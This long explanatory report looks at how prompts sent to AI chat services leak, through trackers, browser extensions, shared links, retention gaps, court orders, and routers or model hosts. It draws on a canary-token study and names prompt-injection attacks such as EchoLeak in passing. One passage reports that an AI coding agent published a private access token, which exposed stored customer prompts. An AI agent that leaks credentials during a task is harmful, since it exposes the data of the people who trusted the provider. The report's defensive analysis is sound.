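The count of nine platforms that leak prompts may be too low. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, none of them among the nine, sent readable prompts to Clarity. The difference may be due to how the data was searched, since Jazlan and colleagues decompressed it first, while Bekos and colleagues describe searching for plain and web-encoded text. The products may also have changed between the two tests. Bekos and colleagues ran only one session for each combination of product and account, which their reviewers raised as a concern.

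### Cookie choices, paid plans and open links

In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested fewer products under more conditions. The team, based mostly at the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, released the full study in September 2026.

| | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 42 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
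| Location | Eastern United States | Spain |
| Cookies | Accepted | Accepted, rejected or ignored |
| Accounts | Mostly free accounts | None, free and paid |
| Content they looked for | Titles and prompts | Titles, prompts, chat links and screenshots |
| Provider's own trackers | Left out | Included for Google, Microsoft and Meta |
| Products that leaked content | 21 websites | 6 websites and 3 apps |

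All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* reports that five websites passed on links to chats, and that Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat passed on chat titles. Perplexity's Android app sent users' typed text to Wingify, a company that runs tests for app developers.

The studies disagree partly because their definitions differ. Gemini sends titles to Google's own analytics service, which Bekos and colleagues didn't count as a third party. They also didn't count a link to a chat as a leak of its content, so Claude does not appear on their list. Definitions don't explain why ChatGPT and DeepSeek sent titles in the American test but are not among the three services that did so in Spain, though location or a change to the websites might.

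Rejecting cookies helped only partly, leaving 80.8% of the outside services active, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). That figure counts companies contacted, not chats leaked. A better guide to the risk is that trackers continued to collect data on four of the nine services, according to *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the study. On Claude, rejecting cookies stopped Meta's tracker and the forwarding of user activity to 11 advertising platforms. Paying made no clear difference on any service. The researchers did not test enterprise plans, so the clinic can't assume that its business account has the same trackers, or that it has none.

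How much a leaked link reveals depends on who can open it. Anyone with the link could read a Grok chat unless the user had changed a setting, and could read a Perplexity chat if the user had no account. A link to an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude chat works only for the chat's owner, so a tracker that receives one can recognise the chat but not read it. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner made this objection to the team's first report, which covered four services in May, and argued that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified. That seems right for ChatGPT and Claude, but a chat's title can be sensitive even when nobody else can open the chat.

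The researchers also put canary tokens in Grok chats. These were unique test links, and a visit to one would show that someone or something had found it. Cornelißen reports 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. The visits don't identify the readers, which could have been automated systems. Zahn reports that the team has no evidence that tracking companies read any conversations.

OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had found on ChatGPT and Grok, and TheLawGPT changed a tracker's settings to stop its leak. Four other companies forwarded the findings to their staff, and two acknowledged them. Perplexity stopped sending chat links to Meta in April 2026, possibly because of a lawsuit. xAI had not replied to the Madrid team by September, five months after the team contacted it, and anyone could still open Grok's chat links.

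### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a program that a user adds to the browser, for example to block advertisements. Many extensions request permission to read and change the pages a user visits. An extension with that permission can read a chat after the browser decrypts it, even if the product has no trackers and the clinic has a strong contract with the provider.

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that a browser extension called Urban VPN Proxy was copying its users' AI chats. The extension had over six million users on Chrome, a 4.7-star rating and a "Featured" badge from Google. Koi found eight such extensions with more than eight million users in total, according to The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*. The extensions collected conversations from eight assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.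 Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that Urban VPN Proxy collected chats even when the VPN was switched off.

Malwarebytes reports in *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) that the chats went to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. The privacy policy disclosed the collection, but Malwarebytes argues that most people would never knowingly have agreed to it. CyberInsider points out that people who installed the extension before July 2025 had no chance to agree, because an automatic update added the feature. As with postmark-mcp, checking the program only at installation would not have been enough.

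This case is much better evidence of actual exposure than the demonstrations on Copilot, because the extensions collected chats from the public for months.

AI assistants that run as browser extensions carry a similar risk. Jazlan and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found such extensions sharing web page content and prompts with trackers. If the administrator used one while reading the clinic's webmail, the extension might be able to read the referral letter without any connector.

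### Shared links and search engines

Most assistants let users share a chat through a link. On all nine services in the Madrid study, anyone with the link could open the chat without logging in, so the link works like a password that people paste into emails and public posts. Trackers can run on the shared page too. Grok's shared pages sent Google, Meta and TikTok a screenshot of the chat and its latest prompt, as well as the link and title.

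Search engines find pages by following links, so a shared chat can end up in their results. In 2025 Google indexed ChatGPT conversations whose users may not have realised that sharing made them public. A researcher later found over 130,000 chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other assistants on the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. Shared Claude chats also appeared in Google's results in July 2026.

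These numbers don't show how many of the chats contained anything private. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of shared conversations, found that longer ones carried a higher privacy risk and that 60% of the private details in them came in the last quarter, so someone who checks only the beginning before sharing is likely to miss them. For example, the administrator might share a chat that begins with a useful template for referral letters and ends with a real patient's medication.

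Revoking the link stops people from opening the original page, but it doesn't delete copies that an archive or a recipient has already saved.

### What users can block and what providers have to fix

Tracking scripts can usually read the browser tab and the address bar, so users can check both for details from the chat. A content blocker can stop many of the scripts from loading, and Bekos and colleagues say this would have prevented the leaks they observed. Private or temporary chats also seem to help. Jazlan and colleagues tested them on seven services and found that none sent content or identity information to a third party, though they tried only one prompt on each. Providers mostly describe these modes in terms of storage and training, so users have little assurance that the modes will keep limiting tracking.

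A content blocker doesn't stop other extensions from reading the page, so they need a separate precaution. The clinic could use the assistant in a browser profile with no extensions, or with only those it has approved.

Users can't block data that the provider's own servers send to other companies. Grok passed chat links and titles to Meta and TikTok this way after users accepted cookies. This traffic doesn't go through the browser, so an outsider can at most infer it from the settings the page loads. For the same reason, a clean browser test doesn't prove that the sharing has stopped, even if it shows that a company has removed its trackers.

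Providers can prevent most of these leaks without giving up analytics. Jazlan and colleagues recommend keeping session replay off chat pages, or at least masking the text, and removing chat identifiers from the addresses that trackers receive. A product can also show descriptive titles in its list of chats while giving every page the same page title, such as "Chat". This would hide a chat's subject from scripts that report only page titles, but a session replay script could still read it in the list.

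## What do retention promises, contracts and the law guarantee?

The clinic can block a tracker in its own browser, but it can't inspect the provider's servers to see what data they keep, so it relies on the provider's promises, the contract behind them and the law. These determine who is responsible for the referral letter and who has to report a leak, but they can't guarantee that no leak will happen. A court can also order the provider to keep data it promised to delete.

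### What zero data retention covers

Anthropic defines zero data retention (ZDR) as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the response, so some data may stay in memory for a while. OpenAI's ZDR keeps a customer's content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and overrides any setting that would store a response.

ZDR is mainly for developers who use a model through an API, which lets one program call another. The clinic's software supplier might therefore have ZDR with Anthropic and still keep every summary in its own chat history.

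The promise also doesn't cover some of the provider's features, because they can't work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which developers submit together for later processing, for 29 days, and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. ZDR customers can still use these features, but Anthropic's ordinary storage rules then apply. The same is true of its connector for MCP servers. If the clinic's supplier used that connector to reach the mailbox, Anthropic could store the letter despite the ZDR agreement. The supplier could avoid this by fetching the letter with its own software and putting the text in the prompt.

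On Google's cloud platform, customers who want no data stored have to change several settings themselves. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, one interface stores conversations unless the developer turns this off. Some models also move cached key-value states to disk for up to 24 hours when memory runs out, unless the customer turns that off. If a developer connects a model to ordinary Google Search, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, and the customer can't prevent it.

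Safety checks continue under zero data retention (ZDR), since a classifier can examine a request while the server is handling it. Anthropic can keep flagged sessions for up to two years even under ZDR. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. If the scanner wrongly flagged a medical photograph of a child, OpenAI would keep a copy for its staff to review. OpenAI can also give a customer written notice and withdraw ZDR for particular models to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

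Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day storage for its Fable and Mythos models, normally even for customers who have ZDR with other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. A small group of reviewers can open it in cases such as a flagged conversation, and a log they can't alter records each access.

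Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative in which the text stays in the customer's own cloud account and automated systems look for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use zero data retention (ZDR) with the Fable models until the alternative is ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar plan. Under both plans, a copy of the text still exists, which the customer has to secure and a court can order the customer to hand over.

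### What the four main providers offer

Consumer plans have much weaker terms. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people review some chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Microsoft advises consumer Copilot users not to enter sensitive information, including health information, that they wouldn't want Microsoft to use for its stated purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user has agreed to their use in training.

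Business terms are better but not always clear. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, data isn't stored by default for most models, but *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, also from Anthropic, gives 30 days as the limit for deleting API data. Both can be true, but the clinic should plan for 30 days. Microsoft doesn't say how long it keeps Azure prompts set aside for human review. A Microsoft employee gave a limit of 30 days in a support forum answer, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

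| Service and date of terms | Default storage | Human review | Main exceptions | Who can get ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer ChatGPT (undated) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Possible, for example to investigate abuse | Legal and security duties | Nobody |
| OpenAI, business ChatGPT (undated) | Until a user or workspace policy deletes it, then up to 30 days | Limited, for example to resolve incidents | Legal and security duties | Not a standard option |
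| OpenAI, API (November 2026) | Abuse logs for up to 30 days, longer for some features | Possible for suspected abuse | Suspected child abuse images, models OpenAI excludes | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude (undated) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Possible for flagged chats and feedback | 5 years with training allowed, 2 years if flagged | Nobody |
| Anthropic, business Claude (undated) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Possible for flagged chats and feedback | 2 years if flagged, 5 years for feedback | Some Enterprise customers, for Claude Code only |
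| Anthropic, API (November 2026) | None or up to 30 days, 30 days for Fable and Mythos | Possible for flagged content | 2 years if flagged | Customers who arrange it with the sales team |
| Google, consumer Gemini (July 2026) | 18 months, or 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off | Yes, for some chats | 3 years for reviewed chats | Nobody |
| Google, Gemini app for Workspace (October 2026) | 18 months unless an administrator changes it | Not without permission | Up to 18 months for feedback | Not a standard option |
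| Google, cloud platform (November 2026) | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | Possible under the standard online terms | 30-day logs for some advanced models | Customers who change the required settings |
| Google, Gemini API (undated) | 55 days | Possible for suspicious projects | Search and maps features | Projects Google approves |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot (August 2026) | 18 months | Yes, with no opt-out | Users can delete chats sooner | Nobody |
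| Microsoft, 365 Copilot (undated) | Administrators decide | Microsoft has opted out of human abuse review | Audit logs also capture prompts and responses | Not a standard option |
| Microsoft, models on Azure (October 2025) | Microsoft gives no period for flagged samples | Possible for flagged content | Features that save conversations | Customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" |

Large customers tend to get the best terms. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from its ordinary prompt logging. According to a Microsoft Q&A answer, zero data retention (ZDR) on Azure typically requires a managed enterprise account. A small clinic will probably get ZDR only through its software supplier, if at all. Approved Azure customers can check that the "ContentLogging" setting is off, but outsiders have few ways to test whether a provider's servers apply such a setting.

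### When a court overrules the delete button

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. They worried that OpenAI was deleting this evidence whenever users deleted chats, and first raised the issue with the court in January 2025.

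On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Willison noted that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers.

The preservation order covered ChatGPT Team, a paid plan for smaller organisations, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. If a small clinic on the Team plan had deleted a chat about a patient in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it.

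OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to in October, commits OpenAI to keeping the data it had already preserved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and a continuing duty to preserve the outputs of certain agreed accounts. A 22 October update to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that The New York Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a set of user data from April to September.

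The publishers also wanted to read chats and asked for a sample of 120 million. The two sides later settled on 20 million. OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample and proposed to search it for relevant chats instead. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, Wang relied on several protections for users: OpenAI would remove identifying details, a protective order limited use of the data, and only the lawyers could see it. OpenAI held tens of billions of consumer logs, so the sample was at most 0.2% of them.

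The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. Most users whose chats were sampled had not tried to delete anything. The publishers' lawyers could get these chats simply because OpenAI still had them.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs that predate its filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She had not yet ruled on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI.

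A court order overrides a user's request to delete data because the company must obey the court first. In American civil cases, each side must preserve relevant evidence and hand over relevant records under its control, including records about people outside the dispute. A company that destroys evidence risks penalties. Providers' contracts make an exception for data that the law requires them to keep, so OpenAI could obey the court without breaking its terms.

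ZDR protected customers from this order because OpenAI had no stored outputs of theirs to preserve. That is much stronger protection than a deletion setting, but a court might still order a provider to start storing data. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), an American court required the file-sharing site TorrentSpy to preserve server data that normally existed only briefly in memory.

### Are chats about legal matters privileged?

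Two American rules let a party in a case withhold some material from the other side. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares for litigation.

Bradley Heppner, a businessman facing fraud charges, used the consumer version of Claude to write about his possible defence and later gave the results to his lawyers. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither rule protected these exchanges. He reasoned that communications with Claude were not confidential and that Heppner had not used it at his lawyers' direction, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026). Investigators found the documents among material seized from Heppner's home, so ZDR would not have kept them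 from the prosecutors.

A federal court in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case that AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* discusses alongside Rakoff's decision. The court refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself, hand over her work with ChatGPT. It treated ChatGPT as a tool and reasoned that typing material into a chatbot does not forfeit work product protection, because a party loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

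The apparent conflict between the rulings is partly explained by their facts. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked for the work. But the rulings still differ on how much it matters that an AI company can read the text, and neither binds other courts. The decision against Heppner also leaves open that the result might be different if a lawyer directed the use of the AI tool, or if the tool were a business product with confidentiality terms.

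Neither rule covers the referral letter, which isn't legal advice. But if a patient sues and the administrator uses a personal chatbot account to look for weaknesses in the clinic's defence, the patient's lawyers might obtain the chatbot's answer. The clinic should therefore ask its own lawyer before using AI this way.

### Laws on health and personal data

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires the clinic to have a business associate agreement (BAA) with any company that handles patients' data on its behalf. The company must protect the data, use it only as the agreement allows, report breaches and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the agreement ends, the company must return or destroy the data if that is feasible.

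A BAA doesn't require immediate deletion. Anthropic offers it as an alternative to ZDR and protects any data it stores with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic's software usually rejects requests from HIPAA accounts to use features outside the agreement, such as the MCP connector, but it doesn't block ZDR customers from using features that ZDR doesn't cover.

Coverage under a business associate agreement (BAA) depends on the exact product. Anthropic's BAA excludes its consumer plans and Claude on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's excludes web searches with live internet access. Google's can cover Gemini in Gmail but not Gemini in Chrome, so an administrator who opens a letter in Gmail and summarises it with Gemini in Chrome may no longer be covered.

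Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the clinic is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the AI company is usually its "processor". The UK has a similar law. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the clinic's documented instructions, keeps the data secure, gets permission before involving other companies, and provides the information the clinic needs to check compliance. When the service ends, the processor must delete or return the data, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. The clinic keeps its own duties after signing and still needs a legal basis for processing health data.

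Both laws also require notice of a breach:

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| AI company tells the clinic | Without unreasonable delay, within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay |
| Clinic tells the regulator | Within 60 days if 500 or more people are affected, otherwise annually | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Clinic tells patients | Within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high |

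These notification deadlines start only when someone discovers the breach or, under HIPAA, when they should have discovered it. An attack like ReLeak might leave no sign that the clinic could notice, so a duty to notify helps only if the provider looks for the theft and recognises it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act directly addresses attacks on AI, requiring high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour or outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

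The duty probably won't cover the clinic's assistant even then, because summarising a letter for an administrator isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Deciding which emergency patients to treat first is on the list, so the duty could apply if the clinic began using the summaries for that.

### Promises, audits and technical limits

A provider that promises not to read or store a letter may still be able to do both. An employee could break the rule, an engineer could turn on the wrong log, or the company could change its terms. An independent audit makes some of these failures less likely.

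SOC 2 is a report by an outside accounting firm on a company's security controls, and sometimes on its confidentiality and privacy controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 certifies that an organisation has a system for identifying and managing security risks. Auditors can check, for example, whether the company removes former employees' access and follows its deletion schedule.

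Auditors normally test samples, not every request, and a certificate isn't evidence that a model resists prompt injection. EchoLeak, for example, used permissions that were working as intended. A certificate also may not cover every part of a product. Google lists SOC 2 and ISO 27001 among Gemini's certifications, but neither covers Gemini Notebook or Gemini in Chrome. The clinic should therefore ask for the full report and check which product and dates it covers and what exceptions the auditors found.

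A technical limit prevents the provider from getting the text, even if it wants to or a court orders it to. Google Workspace's client-side encryption comes close to this. Google states that neither its systems nor its employees have the technical means to access files encrypted this way. But Gemini can't read these files either, so the clinic couldn't both protect the referral letter from Google and have Gemini summarise it. Confidential computing uses special hardware designed to avoid this trade-off.

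A contract gives the clinic a named company that has accepted responsibility, a right to be notified of a leak, and a claim for damages if the company breaks its terms, but it can't prevent the leak. Software contracts often cap damages, commonly at about a year's fees. If the clinic pays $3,000 a year under such a cap, it can recover no more than $3,000, even if a breach costs it far more in legal fees and notices to patients. A higher cap for data breaches is worth negotiating.

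Patients have no contract with the AI company. The GDPR lets them claim compensation from the clinic or the processor for harm caused by a violation. HIPAA gives them no right to sue, although they may have a claim under state law. Regulators can fine both the clinic and the AI company.

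## What happens to prompts that pass through routers and model hosts?

The clinic contracts with the company that sells it the assistant, but that company may pay another to run the model, and the second company may pass the work to a third. Each of them has to decrypt the referral letter before forwarding it, so the seller's privacy promise protects the letter only if every later company keeps a similar one. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published an experiment on such routes. Dragos had put links and passwords in test prompts, and it caught attackers, resellers and an AI lab's own systems using them, including some from prompts it had marked as private.

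### How one request reaches several companies

Some AI labs publish their models' weights, so any company with suitable hardware can run the models and sell access to them. Several hosts may then offer the same model at different prices and speeds. A router chooses a host for developers and saves them from opening an account with each one. Some hosts resell capacity they buy elsewhere. In open marketplaces, the seller with the lowest price gets the request.

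McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026) follows a prompt from a laptop to a router, then to a marketplace seller, and then to a host. If the clinic's software supplier used a route like this, the supplier and three other companies could each read the full letter and the summary, even with TLS on every connection. The clinic would have a contract only with the supplier.

Developers can add a setting to a request to ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store a prompt after answering it. At OpenRouter, this setting restricts the request to endpoints, each of which is one host's version of one model, that have a ZDR policy. The setting selects hosts by their stated policies but doesn't prevent them from saving the text. OpenRouter also doesn't count in-memory caching as storage. In an October 2026 notice, OpenRouter announced that it would screen all requests, including ZDR ones,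 for child sexual abuse material and might keep whatever it flags.

OpenRouter's account settings for training and data storage are easy to confuse. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the news site anoni.net, turning off training excludes hosts that train on prompts but not hosts that store them. By default, OpenRouter allows hosts that may store data, and a separate setting excludes them.

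The flag offers even less protection if a host forwards the request to another company. OpenRouter can remove a host that breaks its stated policy, but it has no agreement with a company it doesn't know about. The clinic's legal protection is also weaker, because a hidden subcontractor may never have signed the terms that HIPAA or the GDPR requires.

### How Dragos traced the leaks

HD Moore, Dragos' chief research officer, led the experiment and described it in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets. The tokens were web links, server names, passwords and AWS keys. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the AWS keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged all activity.

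Dragos put each secret in one request and nowhere else. If somebody later used a key, Dragos could look up which prompt contained it, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting. AWS keys are far too long to guess, so any use of one meant a person or program had obtained text from that prompt.

This identifies the request that leaked, but not always the company that leaked it, because one request may pass through a router and a host. Comparing routes can help identify the company. If secrets leak whenever a certain host handles them, no matter which router delivered them, that host is the likely source.

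Customers normally deal only with the first company on a route, so the researchers also had to identify the others. They included the address of an image on Dragos' server in each request, and any system that fetched the image revealed its IP address and the time of the fetch. They also sent slightly malformed requests to trigger error messages. Each router wraps the error message it receives in one of its own before returning it, so the layers show the chain of companies.

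Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Hidden text like this could change a model's answers without the customer knowing why.

### Attackers inside three hosts

The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three hosts. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that the earliest break-in happened in mid-July and that none of the hosts knew until Dragos told them. The hosts were handling real customers' requests alongside the test prompts, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

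In the largest case, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one host during a few short periods in late October. The attackers got every request from those periods. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers tested some of the keys within hours, listed stored files, searched for more passwords, and tried to create new users so they could get back in later. They made tens of thousands of AWS calls with the keys. If the keys had belonged to a clinic's software supplier, the attackers might have reached its patient database.

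Secrets from two of the hosts turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker had apparently broken into both. On 1 November, this attacker began using ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, to check that the stolen keys still worked.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the host's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this is Dragos' interpretation and is unconfirmed. The attacker might instead have taken the keys from a log of failed requests. If Dragos is right, a ZDR flag could not have protected these requests, because ZDR limits what the host stores after it answers, and the attacker had already copied them by then. In the other two break-ins, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked ZDR.

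These attackers seem to have been looking mainly for passwords and keys, which a referral letter doesn't contain. But an attacker who copies every request also gets the medical letters and can search them later or sell them.

### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Marketplace sellers caused some of the leaks without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest prices, turned on ordinary request logging, and read the prompts that came in. They appeared to be individuals using home internet connections. One person with a Mac in France took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos' test servers as the administrator. The same computer also tested several of the AWS keys.

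One of those AWS keys had passed through a router that was secretly forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace. A stranger in France could therefore have read prompts from router customers who had chosen not to use the marketplace. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding.

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the company also found that some of the marketplace's cheap capacity runs on stolen keys. A seller with a stolen key sends the customer's prompt through someone else's account at an AI company, so the prompt may also end up in that account's logs.

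Developers in China face a similar risk when they use unofficial relay services to reach foreign models. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned about privacy breaches and illegal data trading at these services, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026).

### Links that one lab's systems opened

Between July and October, systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab opened the secret links from more than half of the test prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. They also opened the links from about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so the privacy settings evidently did not stop them. Dragos' report didn't name the lab, but Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) reports that Reuters identified it as MiniMax on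 26 November.

The same systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosts offering MiniMax's models. A customer who chose an American host to keep data out of China could therefore have been wrong about where it went. McDaniel reports that the visits typically came two or three days after the request, whichever router had carried it. The South Korean report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) gives a range of 40 to 130 hours. This delay means something had stored the links, at least for a few days.

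Security software often opens links to look for malware, so an automatic visit to a link in a prompt doesn't prove that a person read the prompt. The visit can still expose data. For example, a program that opens a private link to a patient's scan may receive the scan.

Two other observations are harder to explain as routine scanning. According to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), the visits stopped on 22 October, but researchers then saw attempts to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. The Hacker News reports that these attempts came from a different cloud service and involved only prompts sent to this lab's models.

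In the other observation, a link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy. Dragos takes this to be a copy of the full prompt, but a log containing only links would have been enough. Employees investigating Dragos' complaint may have found the link in such a log and shared it with colleagues. That would be a fairly innocent reason, but someone would still have kept a link from a customer's prompt for more than three weeks.

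### What the companies said

In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026), OpenRouter said it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, and notified all customers who might have been affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number that leaked data. It hasn't named the three providers it removed, and they may not be the three that attackers had broken into.

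OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos' method so it can keep testing hosts, and is checking network routes for hidden forwarding. It will also require evidence before it restores an endpoint's ZDR status. These changes are sensible because a host's written policy can't show whether an intruder or a misconfigured server is copying customers' prompts.

Together AI, one of the hosts that published their own accounts, traced its leak to an AI coding agent. According to Cornelißen, the agent was working on a public GitHub project and published an access token for a private store on Hugging Face. The store contained samples of customers' prompts. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider downloaded the samples and tested secrets found in them. Customers had sent the prompts to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days in June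 and July.

Together AI's last affected date, 14 July, is close to the start of the earliest break-in Dragos found, but Dragos hasn't confirmed that the two incidents are the same. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

Novita, another host, said that a routing error had sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties might have read or stored them. It gave no dates. An error like this could explain why MiniMax's systems opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to other companies. Phala, a host that uses confidential computing, also reported an intrusion.

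According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, MiniMax said in an explanation published on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs, and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that the affected requests included zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests. It said it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties. MiniMax has turned off the monitoring on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs.

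This explanation fits the automatic visits and may be true, but it is incomplete. The News International notes that MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the attempts to download code. Deleting the logged links reduces the risk to customers but makes the company's account harder to check. Atlas Cloud, which resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users of three models to treat any secret they had submitted as exposed.

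### Leaks without hidden companies

Prompts can also leak from a company the user knowingly chose. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI lab, had left a database open to the internet without a password. Anyone who found it could run commands on the database and read over a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. The cause was an ordinary configuration mistake that was not specific to AI.

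A more recent leak, at the AI platform 302.ai, exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026).

A company can avoid outside routers by running its own, but it then has to secure a server that handles all its prompts and usually holds its keys to several AI services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into exposed LiteLLM routers, collected credentials, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

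ZDR would have prevented some of these leaks if the companies had promised it and kept to it:

| Leak | How the text got out | Would ZDR have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest break-in found by Dragos | Attackers apparently copied requests as they arrived | No |
| Marketplace sellers | Sellers read their own request logs | Yes, but a seller who wants the data has no reason to comply |
| Together AI | An outsider downloaded stored samples | Yes |
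| Novita | Requests went on to another company | Only if the other company also complied |
| MiniMax | Monitoring software stored and opened links | It would have prevented the storage, but not an immediate visit to the link |
| DeepSeek | Anyone could open a database of logs | Yes |

### How common are these leaks?

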